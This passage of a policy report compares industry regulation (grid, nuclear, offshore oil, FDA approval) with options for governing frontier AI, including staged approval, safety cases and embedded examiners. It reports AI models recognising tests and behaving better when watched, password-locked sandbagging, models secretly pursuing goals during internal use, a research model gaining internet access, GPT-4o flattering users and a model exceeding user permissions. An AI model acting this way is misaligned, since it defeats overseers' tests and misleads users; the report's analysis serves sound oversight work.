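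In July, FERC ordered NERC to file binding standards by 31 December. NERC had already set itself that deadline, but FERC wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines" (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). FERC also told NERC to create a way to register data centres, which would let it enforce rules against them (Marshall and Tamborrino, *FERC sets speedy timeline to address data centers’ risks to grid reliability*, 2026).

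The draft standards in NERC's *Project 2026-02 Computational Loads* (2026) cover the technical data that grid planners need about a data centre, communication with grid operators, and protective equipment settings. The standards passed their final ballot by mid-October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*), and NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). FERC still has to approve it.

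In April, NERC proposed registering data centres that used at least 20 megawatts, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). The version that went to the final ballot raised the threshold to 50 megawatts and required a higher connection voltage. The narrower scope may be sensible engineering, since small sites matter less individually, or a concession to the companies that commented.

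NERC filed the standards about eight months after authorising the project. One likely reason for this speed is that the power companies, which hold most of the votes, were largely writing rules for others, whereas the cold-weather standard required them to spend money on their own plants.

### Nuclear plants that inspect each other

After Three Mile Island, the companies that ran American reactors realised that one badly run plant could close all the others. In December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise standards across the industry. Joseph Rees, a political scientist, called his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*.

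The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team usually includes staff from other companies' plants, who spend roughly two weeks watching operators, maintenance crews and managers at work. Because these staff run reactors themselves, they know the shortcuts people take. INPO then rates the plant from 1 to 5, with 1 the best, and chief executives hear the ratings at a private meeting with their peers. A bad rating is embarrassing, and it also raises the premiums the company pays to the industry's mutual insurer. The same companies own the insurer, so they all help pay for one another's accidents.

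INPO cannot fine a company or shut a plant. It criticised the management of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then issued a scathing report on the company's leadership, and the company's two top executives soon left. Rees thought INPO's authority depended heavily on the NRC in the background.

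INPO's ratings and reports are confidential. This makes plant managers more likely to admit mistakes to visiting engineers, but it also means the public cannot tell whether INPO is being strict. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. The NRC can read INPO's evaluations and has its own inspectors at every site, so it does not have to rely on INPO alone to judge a plant's condition.

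Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s, and plants spent much more time running. INPO probably contributed, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. INPO's reviewers, like the NRC's inspectors, failed to catch the corrosion at Davis-Besse before 2002.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killed 11 people. Oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, regulated the safety of offshore drilling. It also leased areas of seabed to oil companies and collected billions of dollars a year from them.

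The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill reported in January 2011 that staff at the Minerals Management Service lacked the training and experience in petroleum engineering to oversee deepwater drilling. Companies had moved into much deeper water since the 1990s, but the agency's budget and expertise had not kept up. It had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico, according to an Interior Department review.

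MMS filled the gap by copying many of the American Petroleum Institute's standards into its regulations. But the institute was also the industry's main lobbying group. The commission concluded that this compromised its technical work, and that its standards reflected what its members could agree on more than the best practice. Some important subjects had no standard. Hours before the explosion, the crew ran a pressure test to see whether the well was sealed and wrongly concluded that it was. Neither the regulations nor the industry's written standards explained how to run that test or interpret its result.

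BP had also sent MMS its plan for closing the well temporarily. The crew would replace heavy drilling mud with much lighter seawater, down to about 3,300 feet below the seabed, before setting a backup cement plug. This made the well depend on the cement at the bottom, which turned out to be faulty. MMS approved the plan the same day. An agency can hardly question such a plan if nobody there would notice what is unusual about it.

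MMS also had weak powers to punish. It could halt work, but it could fine companies at most $35,000 a day per violation, while the rig cost BP around $1 million a day. In 1991 it proposed requiring companies to run formal safety management programmes. The industry preferred a voluntary approach, and the programmes were still not mandatory in 2010. BP eventually paid more than $60 billion for the spill, but the risk of such a bill had not made it careful enough.

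The Interior Department broke up MMS within 18 months of the explosion, putting leasing, revenue and safety in separate offices. It made safety management programmes mandatory and later required outside audits of them. A 2016 rule tightened the requirements for well control and for blowout preventers, the heavy valves meant to seal a well in an emergency. The first Trump administration loosened parts of that rule in 2019, and the Biden administration restored some of them in 2023.

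The presidential commission also wanted the oil industry to create its own version of INPO, separate from the American Petroleum Institute. The industry created a Center for Offshore Safety in 2011 but put it inside the institute. Copying INPO would have been difficult anyway. Oil companies compete for leases and guard their drilling methods, whereas most nuclear utilities in 1979 had local monopolies and little to lose by sharing what they knew.

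### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Workers had removed a pump's safety valve for maintenance, and the next shift started the pump without knowing this. Gas escaped and ignited. Britain's Department of Energy was responsible for both regulating platform safety and encouraging oil production. Its inspectors had been on board shortly before the disaster, but Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found their inspections superficial.

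Cullen's 1990 report led Parliament to move offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive, which had no role in promoting oil. Under regulations from 1992, each operator had to submit a safety case identifying what could cause a major accident on its platform and explaining how it would control the danger. The operator still held most of the knowledge, but it could not operate unless the regulator's specialists accepted its case.

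Britain has not had another offshore disaster on that scale, and serious gas leaks have become less common. The safety-case regime probably helped, but production has also declined and equipment has improved.

Offshore safety case regimes can leave gaps. Australia adopted one in the 1990s, but in 2009 a well at the Montara field blew out and leaked oil for more than ten weeks. A small department of the Northern Territory government was responsible for overseeing the well itself. An inquiry found that the department had done little more than approve what the company sent it.

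### Fukushima

The tsunami of 11 March 2011 flooded the backup generators at Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission, led by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa. In July 2012 the commission called the accident "man-made" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

Before the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan's main nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Its officials lacked specialist knowledge, and many moved to other jobs in the ministry after a few years. The parliamentary commission that investigated the accident found that they depended on the operators for expertise, and that the operators used this to delay or weaken new rules. In the early 1990s, another official safety body considered whether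 plants should prepare for a long loss of all electric power, the kind of failure that led to the meltdowns in 2011. It asked the operators to explain in writing why this preparation was unnecessary.

The regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all power, but they did not make TEPCO act. In 2008, TEPCO's own engineers calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, far above the height the plant was protected against. Managers asked for more study instead of building defences. TEPCO gave the regulator that estimate on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

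The regulator had the formal power to order improvements or close the plant. It had not learned from an earlier scandal. In 2000, an engineer who had worked on TEPCO's reactors reported that the company had falsified inspection records. Officials gave his name to TEPCO and took two years to make the case public.

The commission's explanation is incomplete, because the Onagawa plant, further north, had the same regulator, faced a tsunami of about 13 metres and shut down safely. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, had chosen to build on higher ground, a decision the weak regulator left to the companies.

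Japan created a new Nuclear Regulation Authority in September 2012, outside the ministry that promotes nuclear power, and restricted its staff from moving back there. In 2021 the Authority barred TEPCO from running one of its plants because of security failures, and in 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because an active fault might lie beneath it. But it still depends on companies' data. The Authority learned from a tip about a problem with the earthquake data Chubu Electric used in a safety review of its Hamaoka plant, and in January 2026 the company admitted that it might have chosen the data improperly.

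### What separates the better cases

| Case | Who held the knowledge | Who could check it | Who could punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| American grid since 2005 | Power companies | NERC and FERC | NERC and FERC, with large fines |
| American nuclear plants since 1979 | Plant operators | INPO's visiting teams and NRC inspectors | The NRC, by closing a plant; the insurer, through premiums |
| American offshore oil before 2010 | Oil companies and contractors | MMS, with too few experts | MMS, mostly with small fines |
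| British offshore oil since 1992 | Platform operators | Health and Safety Executive specialists | The same body, by rejecting a safety case |
| Japanese nuclear plants before 2011 | TEPCO and other operators | A regulator that relied on them for expertise | The same regulator, which rarely used its powers |

Industry held most of the knowledge in every case in the table, so this cannot explain why some cases went better. The cases differed more in whether anyone outside the company could understand its evidence. FERC does not write standards, but its staff knew enough to see that "reasonable cost" was a loophole. MMS had nobody who would reliably have seen the danger in BP's plan.

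Regulators also have to be willing to say no to industry. The Japanese regulator, MMS in the US, and the British regulator before Piper Alpha could all halt work, but each worked for a department that wanted more production. This arrangement is the most consistent pattern in the failures, and the official inquiries in all three countries criticised it.

Who writes the industry's standards also matters. NERC answers to independent trustees and to FERC, while the American Petroleum Institute answered to the companies it lobbied for. INPO also had the advantage that an accident at one member's plant hurt the others, through insurance and the threat of a general shutdown. But shared risk is not enough. Every Japanese operator eventually had to shut its reactors after Fukushima, and that prospect had not led them to police TEPCO.

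Five cases are weak evidence for any general rule, especially since people study Deepwater Horizon and Fukushima because they were disasters. Other regulators may have had the same faults and avoided disaster by luck. American nuclear plants may also have been lucky. They have run for about 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without a meltdown. At the worldwide rate of roughly one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, the chance of that would be about one in three even if INPO had achieved nothing. If the three meltdowns at Fukushima count as one accident, the chance rises to about one in two.

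The conditions also tend to occur together. Britain changed its offshore regulator, its rules and the burden of proof at almost the same time, and Japan replaced its regulator while rewriting its safety standards. Nobody can tell from these cases how much each change contributed, or whether a regulator with excellent engineers could be effective without the power to close a plant.

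## Would staged approval work for AI models?

The FDA's greatest power is that nobody can sell a new drug without its approval. Several proposals would give a regulator the same power over frontier models. Staged approval already works tolerably for AI that does one job, such as reading an eye scan. It suits general-purpose models much less well, because they don't meet most of the conditions that drug approval relies on, and because a company may use a new model in the riskiest ways before applying to sell it.

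### The proposals

In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, drew on interviews with 20 experts to compare general-purpose models with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices. It thought the models were at least as complex and potentially as dangerous. It recommended that developers prove a model's safety to a regulator before putting it on the market, and that outside auditors check the evidence. Some high-risk uses would need a second approval.

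The AI Now Institute is more doubtful. It thinks the FDA's methods suit finished applications better than the base models they are built on, because nobody can list in advance every harm a general-purpose model might cause. For base models, it suggests learning from financial regulation, which deals with failures that spread from one institution to others.

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) proposes a much more detailed plan, based mainly on how the US aviation regulator approves new aircraft designs. It would cover any model that a company plans to train with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Before training, the company would submit its design, its security arrangements and a forecast of the model's abilities at several points during training. During training, the regulator would compare the model with the forecast and could pause the work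 if the model was far ahead. Meanwhile, the company and the regulator would agree on a list of safety requirements and a test for each. The company would run the tests after training, and the regulator would verify them. If the model passed, the regulator would approve it for use in stated settings and could recall it later.

Drug regulation has nothing quite like these forecasts. A company would have good reason to make them accurate, because predicting too little would risk a pause and predicting too much would mean paying for security it didn't need.

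Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, revived the idea in October 2026 (Shibu, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*, 2026). *Hinton最新访谈* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese account of his interview, reports that it had come up at a closed briefing for US senators he had just attended. Hinton cautioned that senators who go to such briefings are already worried about AI and may not represent Congress. *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (IT之家, 2026) notes that OpenAI had shelved a new model after the company's own tests raised doubts about whether it stayed within the permissions users gave it. Companies currently decide for themselves whether to hold a model back.

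Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studied the FDA's review deadlines, is sceptical. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) gives four reasons why approval fits frontier models badly. The product is hard to define, the harms are too uncertain to estimate their probability reliably, the risks may spread, and many people and companies take part in building and using a model. Carpenter and Ezell object to copying the FDA too simply, but think better tests and experience with other AI rules could overcome some of these problems.

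### What would the regulator approve?

A drug application covers one compound, made in a stated way and taken at a stated dose. An AI product is harder to define. Its behaviour depends on the model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training, and also on the instructions the company adds, the tools the model can use, the filters around it and how long it may work on a problem. A regulator that approved only the weights would miss much of what makes a model safe or dangerous. If it approved the whole package, it would have to review it again whenever any part changed.

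Salvador would use computing power to decide which models need approval, because companies can measure it and know it in advance. But a threshold that catches every dangerous model today could miss equally capable ones two years later. Gopher, the best model of 2021, had 280 billion weights, and by late 2023 a model with 7 billion outperformed it. Lowering the threshold would require many more companies to seek approval.

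The FDA also approves a drug for a particular use. Doctors may prescribe it for something else, but they take responsibility for that choice. Nobody has that role when someone thinks of a new use for a chatbot.

It is also unclear at what point an AI model should need approval. The Ada Lovelace Institute discusses reports that people had used GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to write code for stealing personal information. The risk may have arisen in training, when the model learned to write code, or at release, when OpenAI gave the public access to it. The routes to harm from medical products are well understood and start when the company distributes the product, the step the FDA controls.

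A regulator could avoid some of these problems by approving uses instead of models, as AI Now prefers. Tutoring software would need evidence about pupils, and a prescribing system evidence about patients. This would address many everyday harms, but a model can have some dangerous abilities whatever use is approved. For example, a model sold for tutoring might also be good at breaking into a bank's computers.

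### What would a trial measure?

In the heart pill trial described earlier, researchers would count heart attacks, and the FDA would weigh the benefit against the side effects. AI Now points out that there is no agreed measure of an AI system's benefits, so policymakers have focused on its risks. A regulator that considers only harms will tend to reject too many products, since every useful product does some harm.

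The harms are also hard to quantify. American aviation rules cap the expected number of casualties from certain hazards of a commercial rocket launch at 0.0001. Nobody can do that calculation for a frontier model. Salvador is not sure that a regulator would need to, and is more worried about how to write a list of requirements that covers every serious danger and how to find a reliable test for each. Carpenter and Ezell warn that regulators may also wrongly assume that no future accident will be much worse than the worst so far.

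Trials can answer narrower questions. In an experiment published in 2024, OpenAI gave 100 people tasks related to making a biological weapon. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use GPT-4. The model helped slightly at most, and the difference was too small to rule out chance. The result can't be applied to today's far more capable models, but the experiment had the same design as a drug trial, with a comparison group and an outcome chosen in advance. A regulator could require a new experiment like this for each generation of models, but it would have to know which dangers to test for.

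### Thirty million clean conversations

Suppose a company tests a model in 30 million conversations and never finds it giving dangerous medical advice. By the 3/n rule from drug trials, the true failure rate is probably below 3 in 30 million, or 1 in 10 million. Even at that rate, a service that handles a billion conversations a day could give dangerous advice up to 100 times a day.

| Test conversations with no failure | Failure rate is probably below | Failures still possible per day, at a billion conversations |
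|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

Running a test conversation costs much less than testing a drug on a patient, so a company could run billions of them, but at that scale another AI model would have to check the answers. If that model missed half of the failures, 30 million conversations with no detected failures would show only that the failure rate was probably below 1 in 5 million. At a billion conversations a day, that could still mean up to 200 failures a day.

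Whether 100 failures a day is acceptable depends on what the failures are. If they are bad medical advice, the model may still do better than doctors, who also give bad advice. But even one failure could be too many if it gives someone instructions that would actually help them make a biological weapon.

The rule also assumes that the test conversations are a fair sample of real ones. Some users look for wording that gets past a model's safeguards, and they can share what they find. A failure that never came up in 30 million ordinary conversations could then happen thousands of times in a day.

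### When the model recognises the test

The calculation is worthless if the model behaves differently in tests than in normal use. Volkswagen put software in 11 million diesel cars that cut their emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. An AI model may learn to do something similar without anyone intending it. Researchers have found that recent models can often detect tests, and that some behave better when they do.

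A model that behaved perfectly whenever it recognised a test could pass all 30 million test conversations and still fail in one real conversation out of every 1,000. That would be a million failures a day, and more of the same tests would not reveal them.

Drug researchers deal with a related problem by hiding who is getting the drug. AI testers can likewise try to hide the test, for example by replaying real users' conversations, but they can't easily be sure that this has worked.

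A company could also cheat. Salvador cites research on training a model to seem less capable unless the prompt contains a password. A regulator would therefore need a way to confirm that the model it tested is the one the company is running.

### Small steps and frequent changes

Early drug trials expose few people, so a bad drug does limited damage. AI companies can do something similar. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in four steps over about nine months, starting with the smallest version. A regulator could let 10,000 people use a new model for a month before anyone else. If each person had ten conversations a day, they would have 3 million in total, enough to reveal most kinds of failure that happen more often than once in a million. Real conversations would also be better evidence than a laboratory test.

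Staged release helps less when the harm falls on people other than the user. A dangerous pill mostly hurts the people who take it, but one of those 10,000 users could use the model to attack a hospital's computers. And once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot expand access in stages or take the weights back if something goes wrong.

Approved drugs also stay the same, while AI companies change their models all the time. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI's standard tests had missed the problem, and the company withdrew the update within days. A regulator that had to approve every change might have stopped the update, but it could also have delayed the repair. The NRC handles the same difficulty with reactors through change control, which lets owners make minor changes without its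 approval.

### AI medical devices

The FDA already reviews AI. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, a program that looks for eye damage from diabetes in photographs of the retina. The company had tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care clinics, with pass marks set in advance. It detected about 87% of the patients who had the disease and correctly cleared about 90% of those who did not. The program had one task, doctors could check its answers against a careful examination, and the company sold the same version it had tested.

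Congress created another option in December 2022 for programs that will change. A company can ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. In the plan, the company lists the changes, explains how it will test each one and assesses the risks. The maker of an eye-screening program might plan to retrain it on photographs from a new camera, and to release the new version only if it still detected at least 87% of cases. If the FDA approved the plan, the company could make that change without asking again, but it would need a new review to use the program to look for a different disease.

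A similar plan could work for parts of a frontier model. A regulator could let a company tighten its filters or fix a security hole at any time, but require it to get permission before giving the model access to bank accounts. A plan for a new training run would be much harder to write, because even the developer can't be sure what the new model will be able to do.

FDA review of AI is also less strict than the comparison with drugs suggests. The agency had approved more than 800 AI devices by May 2024, according to Salvador, but most AI devices do not go through anything like a Phase 3 trial. Instead, the maker usually shows that the device is similar enough to one already on sale. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns of "predicate creep", in which each generation of a device resembles the last, but successive generations gradually move away from the use the FDA originally approved. The agency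 has also begun to let some digital health devices reach patients before it authorises them.

Chatbots are even harder to assess. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked how it should assess the risks of medical devices that use generative AI, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. American and British officials say they are working on rules that suit such products better, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. The FDA has the most experience of approving AI and is still asking how to judge medical chatbots, so a new agency could hardly expect to judge a general-purpose model.

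### Loosening supervision in stages

A regulator could also approve an AI system in stages, with less human supervision at each stage. For a system that prescribes acne creams from a short list, a physician might have to approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then check only a weekly sample.

If the physicians found no serious mistakes in the first 100 patients, the true rate of serious mistakes would probably be below 3%, and after 500 patients it would probably be below 0.6%. That evidence may be good enough for acne creams, where most mistakes are mild and easy to reverse, but it would be far too weak for blood thinners, which can kill a patient who gets the wrong dose.

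Hospitals give new doctors more independence in stages. Drug trials have no equivalent, but the same approach could suit AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. A company might first let an agent prepare payments for a person to approve, then let it make small payments that someone reviews later. The stages would protect people only if a bad result at one stage stopped the agent from moving to the next.

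### Use inside the company

A drug company earns nothing from a drug until it can sell it, so the FDA can control the drug by controlling sales. But an AI company can benefit from a model without selling it, by having it write code or run experiments. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) predicts that companies will first use their most advanced systems internally. They may never release some of them, because they could gain more by keeping them from competitors.

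Stix and colleagues, mostly from Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, worry most about a model that secretly pursues its own goals while helping to build its successors. A company could also gain a great deal of power from such models without the public or the government noticing. A thief could copy the weights as soon as training ended. A regulator that waited until a company applied to sell the model would be too late to prevent any of this.

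Requiring approval before public release might even make the problem worse. If approval took a year, the company could use the model in-house for that year while everyone else waited, and the most capable systems would stay out of public view for longer.

Other industries have rules that apply before sale. Drug companies need the FDA's permission to begin human trials, and Stix and colleagues found restrictions on internal use in the rules for dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides. They also examined more than 20 passed or proposed legal texts on AI and found that the word "deploy" could usually cover more than public release. So a legislature could extend approval to internal use without a new legal concept, though it would be wise to state in the law that internal use is covered.

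Salvador's plan does this by requiring permission to train a model and including internal use among the settings that need approval. The plan is weakest on enforcement. Large training runs are fairly easy to detect because they need so much computing power, but an engineer could quietly copy a finished model and start using it. Salvador considers this one of the hardest problems and suggests protecting employees who report it. The Volkswagen fraud came out in 2015 after an employee ignored his supervisors' instructions and told regulators about the software.

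Medicine has a smaller version of this gap. Some hospitals build AI models for their own patients. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, former FDA head Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use, instead of regulating them as commercial devices or leaving them unregulated.

### Delay, cost and the large companies

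Companies replace frontier models much faster than a drug can get through trials and review. A regulator that worked at the FDA's pace would often approve models that were already out of date, and people would have gone without any benefits from them in the meantime. This is the strongest part of Thierer and Chilson's warning about stagnation.

Salvador replies that the regulator and the company can plan the tests while the model is still training, so the review adds less time at the end. The proposal would also cover only the few largest models. Salvador still considers the risk to America's lead in AI a serious unsolved problem. The FDA can stop unapproved drugs at the border, but it is much harder to stop people from downloading a foreign model.

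The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that approval could also protect large companies from competition, as the cost of trials does in medicine. The effect could be weaker in AI, since training a leading model already costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A $10 million review would add only 2% to a $500 million project, and a threshold based on computing power would exempt most small developers.

A more worrying advantage for large companies is their influence over the rules. Microsoft lobbied for licences, and the AI Now Institute asked whether licensing would favour established firms. It also pointed out that a regulator might have to run its tests on computers rented from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which all sell AI products.

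Still, the power to keep a product off the market gives a regulator leverage that fines do not, because large technology companies can treat a fine as a cost of doing business. Carpenter and Ezell, in a passage that Salvador quotes, observe that drug companies have a strong reason to behave well in front of the FDA because their profits depend on getting new drugs approved. AI companies need new models even more often, so an approval regulator could have a lot of influence over them.

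### Free speech

In the United States, a developer could argue that requiring a licence to release a model violates the First Amendment's protection of speech. Courts are particularly suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that block speech before it happens. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to export Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. A federal district court agreed in 1996 that his code was speech, but the case ended without setting a binding precedent.

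In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms, because they can communicate ideas to other researchers, but not its weights. They expect courts to allow an approval requirement even if some protection applies, as long as developers get fair procedures. Secrecy rules for AI research would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

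Court rulings on licensing speech could complicate staged approval, however. In a 1965 case on film licensing, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly and to bear the burden of proof. If judges treated a model like a film, the government might have to prove that the model was dangerous, whereas the FDA makes drug companies prove that their products are safe. Courts have been less strict about permits that don't depend on what people say, such as those for using a public park. Testing whether a model can break into computers would therefore be easier for a regulator to defend in court than testing whether it spreads misinformation.

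Congress would also have to give an agency clear authority to approve models, because the Supreme Court now expects explicit permission for rules of great economic or political importance. But Mark and Scher think the biggest obstacle to approval is slow agency rulemaking. A regulator might spend two years writing a rule about a test, and by then the models could have learned to recognise the test.

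## Would safety cases, inspectors and industry standards work for AI?

Nuclear regulators license reactors without testing a meltdown, so their methods look more promising than clinical trials for AI, whose worst failures nobody wants to test. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. But many of these concern nuclear weapons rather than power stations, and discuss arms races, treaties or an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

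A newer group of works deals with safety rules within a country, and Hatz finds them quite optimistic that governments can adapt proven rules to AI. They propose that developers show that risks stay below thresholds set in advance. They also favour a single outside regulator with its own technical experts, and a duty to report near misses as well as accidents. Some would let private auditors check a company's governance and security but keep the most safety-critical tests for a public body.

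The review also gives reasons to be cautious about the comparison. AI is software, which changes faster than reactors do and is harder to monitor. Governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, while private companies lead in AI. Nuclear history happened only once, so nobody knows what different rules would have achieved. Hatz still thinks the comparison is useful, because it is informative to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is a fair defence of the research, but a legislator who wants to copy a particular tool has to know whether the conditions it depends on can be met in AI.

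### Safety cases

A safety case consists of a claim, evidence for it, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. The table sketches an invented safety case for restarting the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI stopped both from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

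| Part | Example | What a reviewer might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model cannot reach the internet during training | Can it reach other computers inside the company? |
| Argument | The only ways out are the network connection and a flaw in the software that isolates the model, and engineers have closed both | Could an engineer run code that the model wrote on a connected machine? |
| Evidence | Engineers removed the connection, and other models spent two weeks trying to break out and failed | Is the new model better at breaking out than the ones that tried? |

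A reviewer could ask any of these questions without knowing how to train a model, though judging the answers would take an expert.

During the pause, OpenAI published its first guidelines on the subject. It wants companies to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an aspiration. By November the company had introduced them, and it now requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

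AI companies already publish safety frameworks, which set policy for the whole company. A safety case covers one system, so a developer can use it to explain how it followed its own policy, as *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) points out. Writing down the argument that a system is safe also makes gaps in the argument easier to find.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as being about deployment "in a given context". A reactor has one site and one job, but a chatbot has millions of users with different purposes. A safety case that covered all of them would be vague, and a separate case for each would never be finished. Containment during training is a much better subject for a safety case, because it concerns one system in a known setting.

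A safety case can also become a formality. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites research on Japanese nuclear governance before Fukushima, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge behind formal compliance. The paper recommends that AI companies record the risks they accepted and their reasons, so that outsiders can see whether anyone took the problem seriously. When a company both writes and approves its own safety case, no outsider can reject a weak one the way Britain's offshore regulator can.

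### Calculating risk without failure rates

OpenAI expects that making AI safety cases as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors will be hard, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity. A related objection is that AI has no component failure rates. Engineers can estimate how often a backup generator fails from the records of many generators, but nobody has such records for the parts of a frontier model.

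A company could try to measure how often its safeguards fail. Suppose a model answers 1% of disguised requests for help with a biological weapon, a separate filter misses 2% of those answers, and staff who look for suspicious accounts miss 10% of the people involved. If these failures are independent, one attempt in 50,000 succeeds. But a disguise that gets past the model may well get past the filter too. If the filter misses half of the model's answers to these requests rather than 2%, one attempt in 2,000 succeeds.

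Generators share faults by accident, whereas an attacker looks for a shared fault and can use it again. The company would also have measured the 1% by testing known tricks on an existing model, so the figure could be wrong by the next release. If a model hides its aims during tests, there may be no meaningful figure to use in the calculation.

The objection is therefore a good one against any claim to know the total risk, but weaker against safety cases in general. For years before the first large risk assessment, American regulators licensed reactors by listing accidents that a plant had to survive. Engineers can also ask how each part of a system could fail and what would follow, without knowing how often it would fail. Kierans and colleagues cite research in which methods like this, from aviation and medical devices, revealed hazards in machine learning systems, although they had to be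 combined with continuous monitoring after release.

Early reactor engineers, however, knew from physics roughly how hot the metal around the fuel could get before it became brittle, and could require a margin below that temperature. Nobody knows a comparable limit for an AI model, such as a test score below which it could not escape from its container.

Safety cases are difficult even for AI with a narrower job. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, looked at AI for designing, running and maintaining nuclear plants. They found few examples of safety cases for AI in industries of this kind, and the ones they cite concern hypothetical systems. They expect it to be hard for traditional safety cases to provide the certainty that nuclear uses require.

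### Screening model updates

Suppose a regulator adapted the NRC's screening questions for reactor changes to an approved AI coding assistant. The assistant's maker wants to train it further to handle longer tasks and to let it run commands on customers' servers.

| Question, adapted from the NRC's | Further training | Access to servers |
|---|---|---|
| Would a known failure become more than minimally more likely or more harmful? | Tests can answer this for common failures but not rare ones | Yes, because mistakes would affect live systems |
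| Would a safeguard become more likely to fail? | The company can repeat known attacks but not unknown ones | The same, with new attacks to consider |
| Could there be a new type of accident? | Nobody can rule it out | Yes, such as deleting a customer's data |
| Would the change go beyond a limit in the approval? | Only if the approval limited the model's abilities and a test can measure them | Yes, if the approval listed the permitted tools |
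| Has the company changed its methods of analysis? | Its records can answer this | Its records can answer this |

Access to the servers clearly needs permission, and an official with no background in machine learning could see why. The further training is much harder to judge. Suppose the assistant does something destructive once in a million tasks, and the update would double that rate. The company would need to test each version on about 24 million tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, according to the formula used for the heart pill trial.

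The regulator would also have to decide what to do when a company doesn't know the answer. Treating "we don't know" as a yes would require a review of almost every training update, while treating it as a no would let the company go ahead with changes it doesn't understand. Before the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, OpenAI could have honestly answered no to most of these questions.

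Regulators could also usefully ask whether the company can undo the change. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that made the model too flattering within days, whereas the San Onofre plant closed for good after a tube in one of its new steam generators leaked. A regulator could let a company release a reversible update to a small group without waiting for approval, and review only irreversible changes itself, such as publishing a model's weights. This would work for problems like flattery, but not if the model could do permanent damage before anyone noticed.

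OpenAI has already accepted some duties of this kind. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out procedures for models covered by Californian and EU law. These procedures apply to released models and, in some cases, to models in internal use that might get around human oversight. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company must revise a model's safety report if further training changes the model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. This duty only ensures that the change is on record, whereas the NRC can refuse a change to a reactor.

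Changes in how a company works may matter as much as changes to its models. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would require developers to report every quarter on how far AI is automating their research, and again after any material change. A model update would not necessarily show that a company had handed most of its experiments to AI agents.

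### Examiners inside the companies

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy document from November, proposes placing federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models, and would review safeguards while a model was still being built. The plan borrows from the supervision of large banks and nuclear plants, and from the Pentagon's practice of stationing staff in weapons factories.

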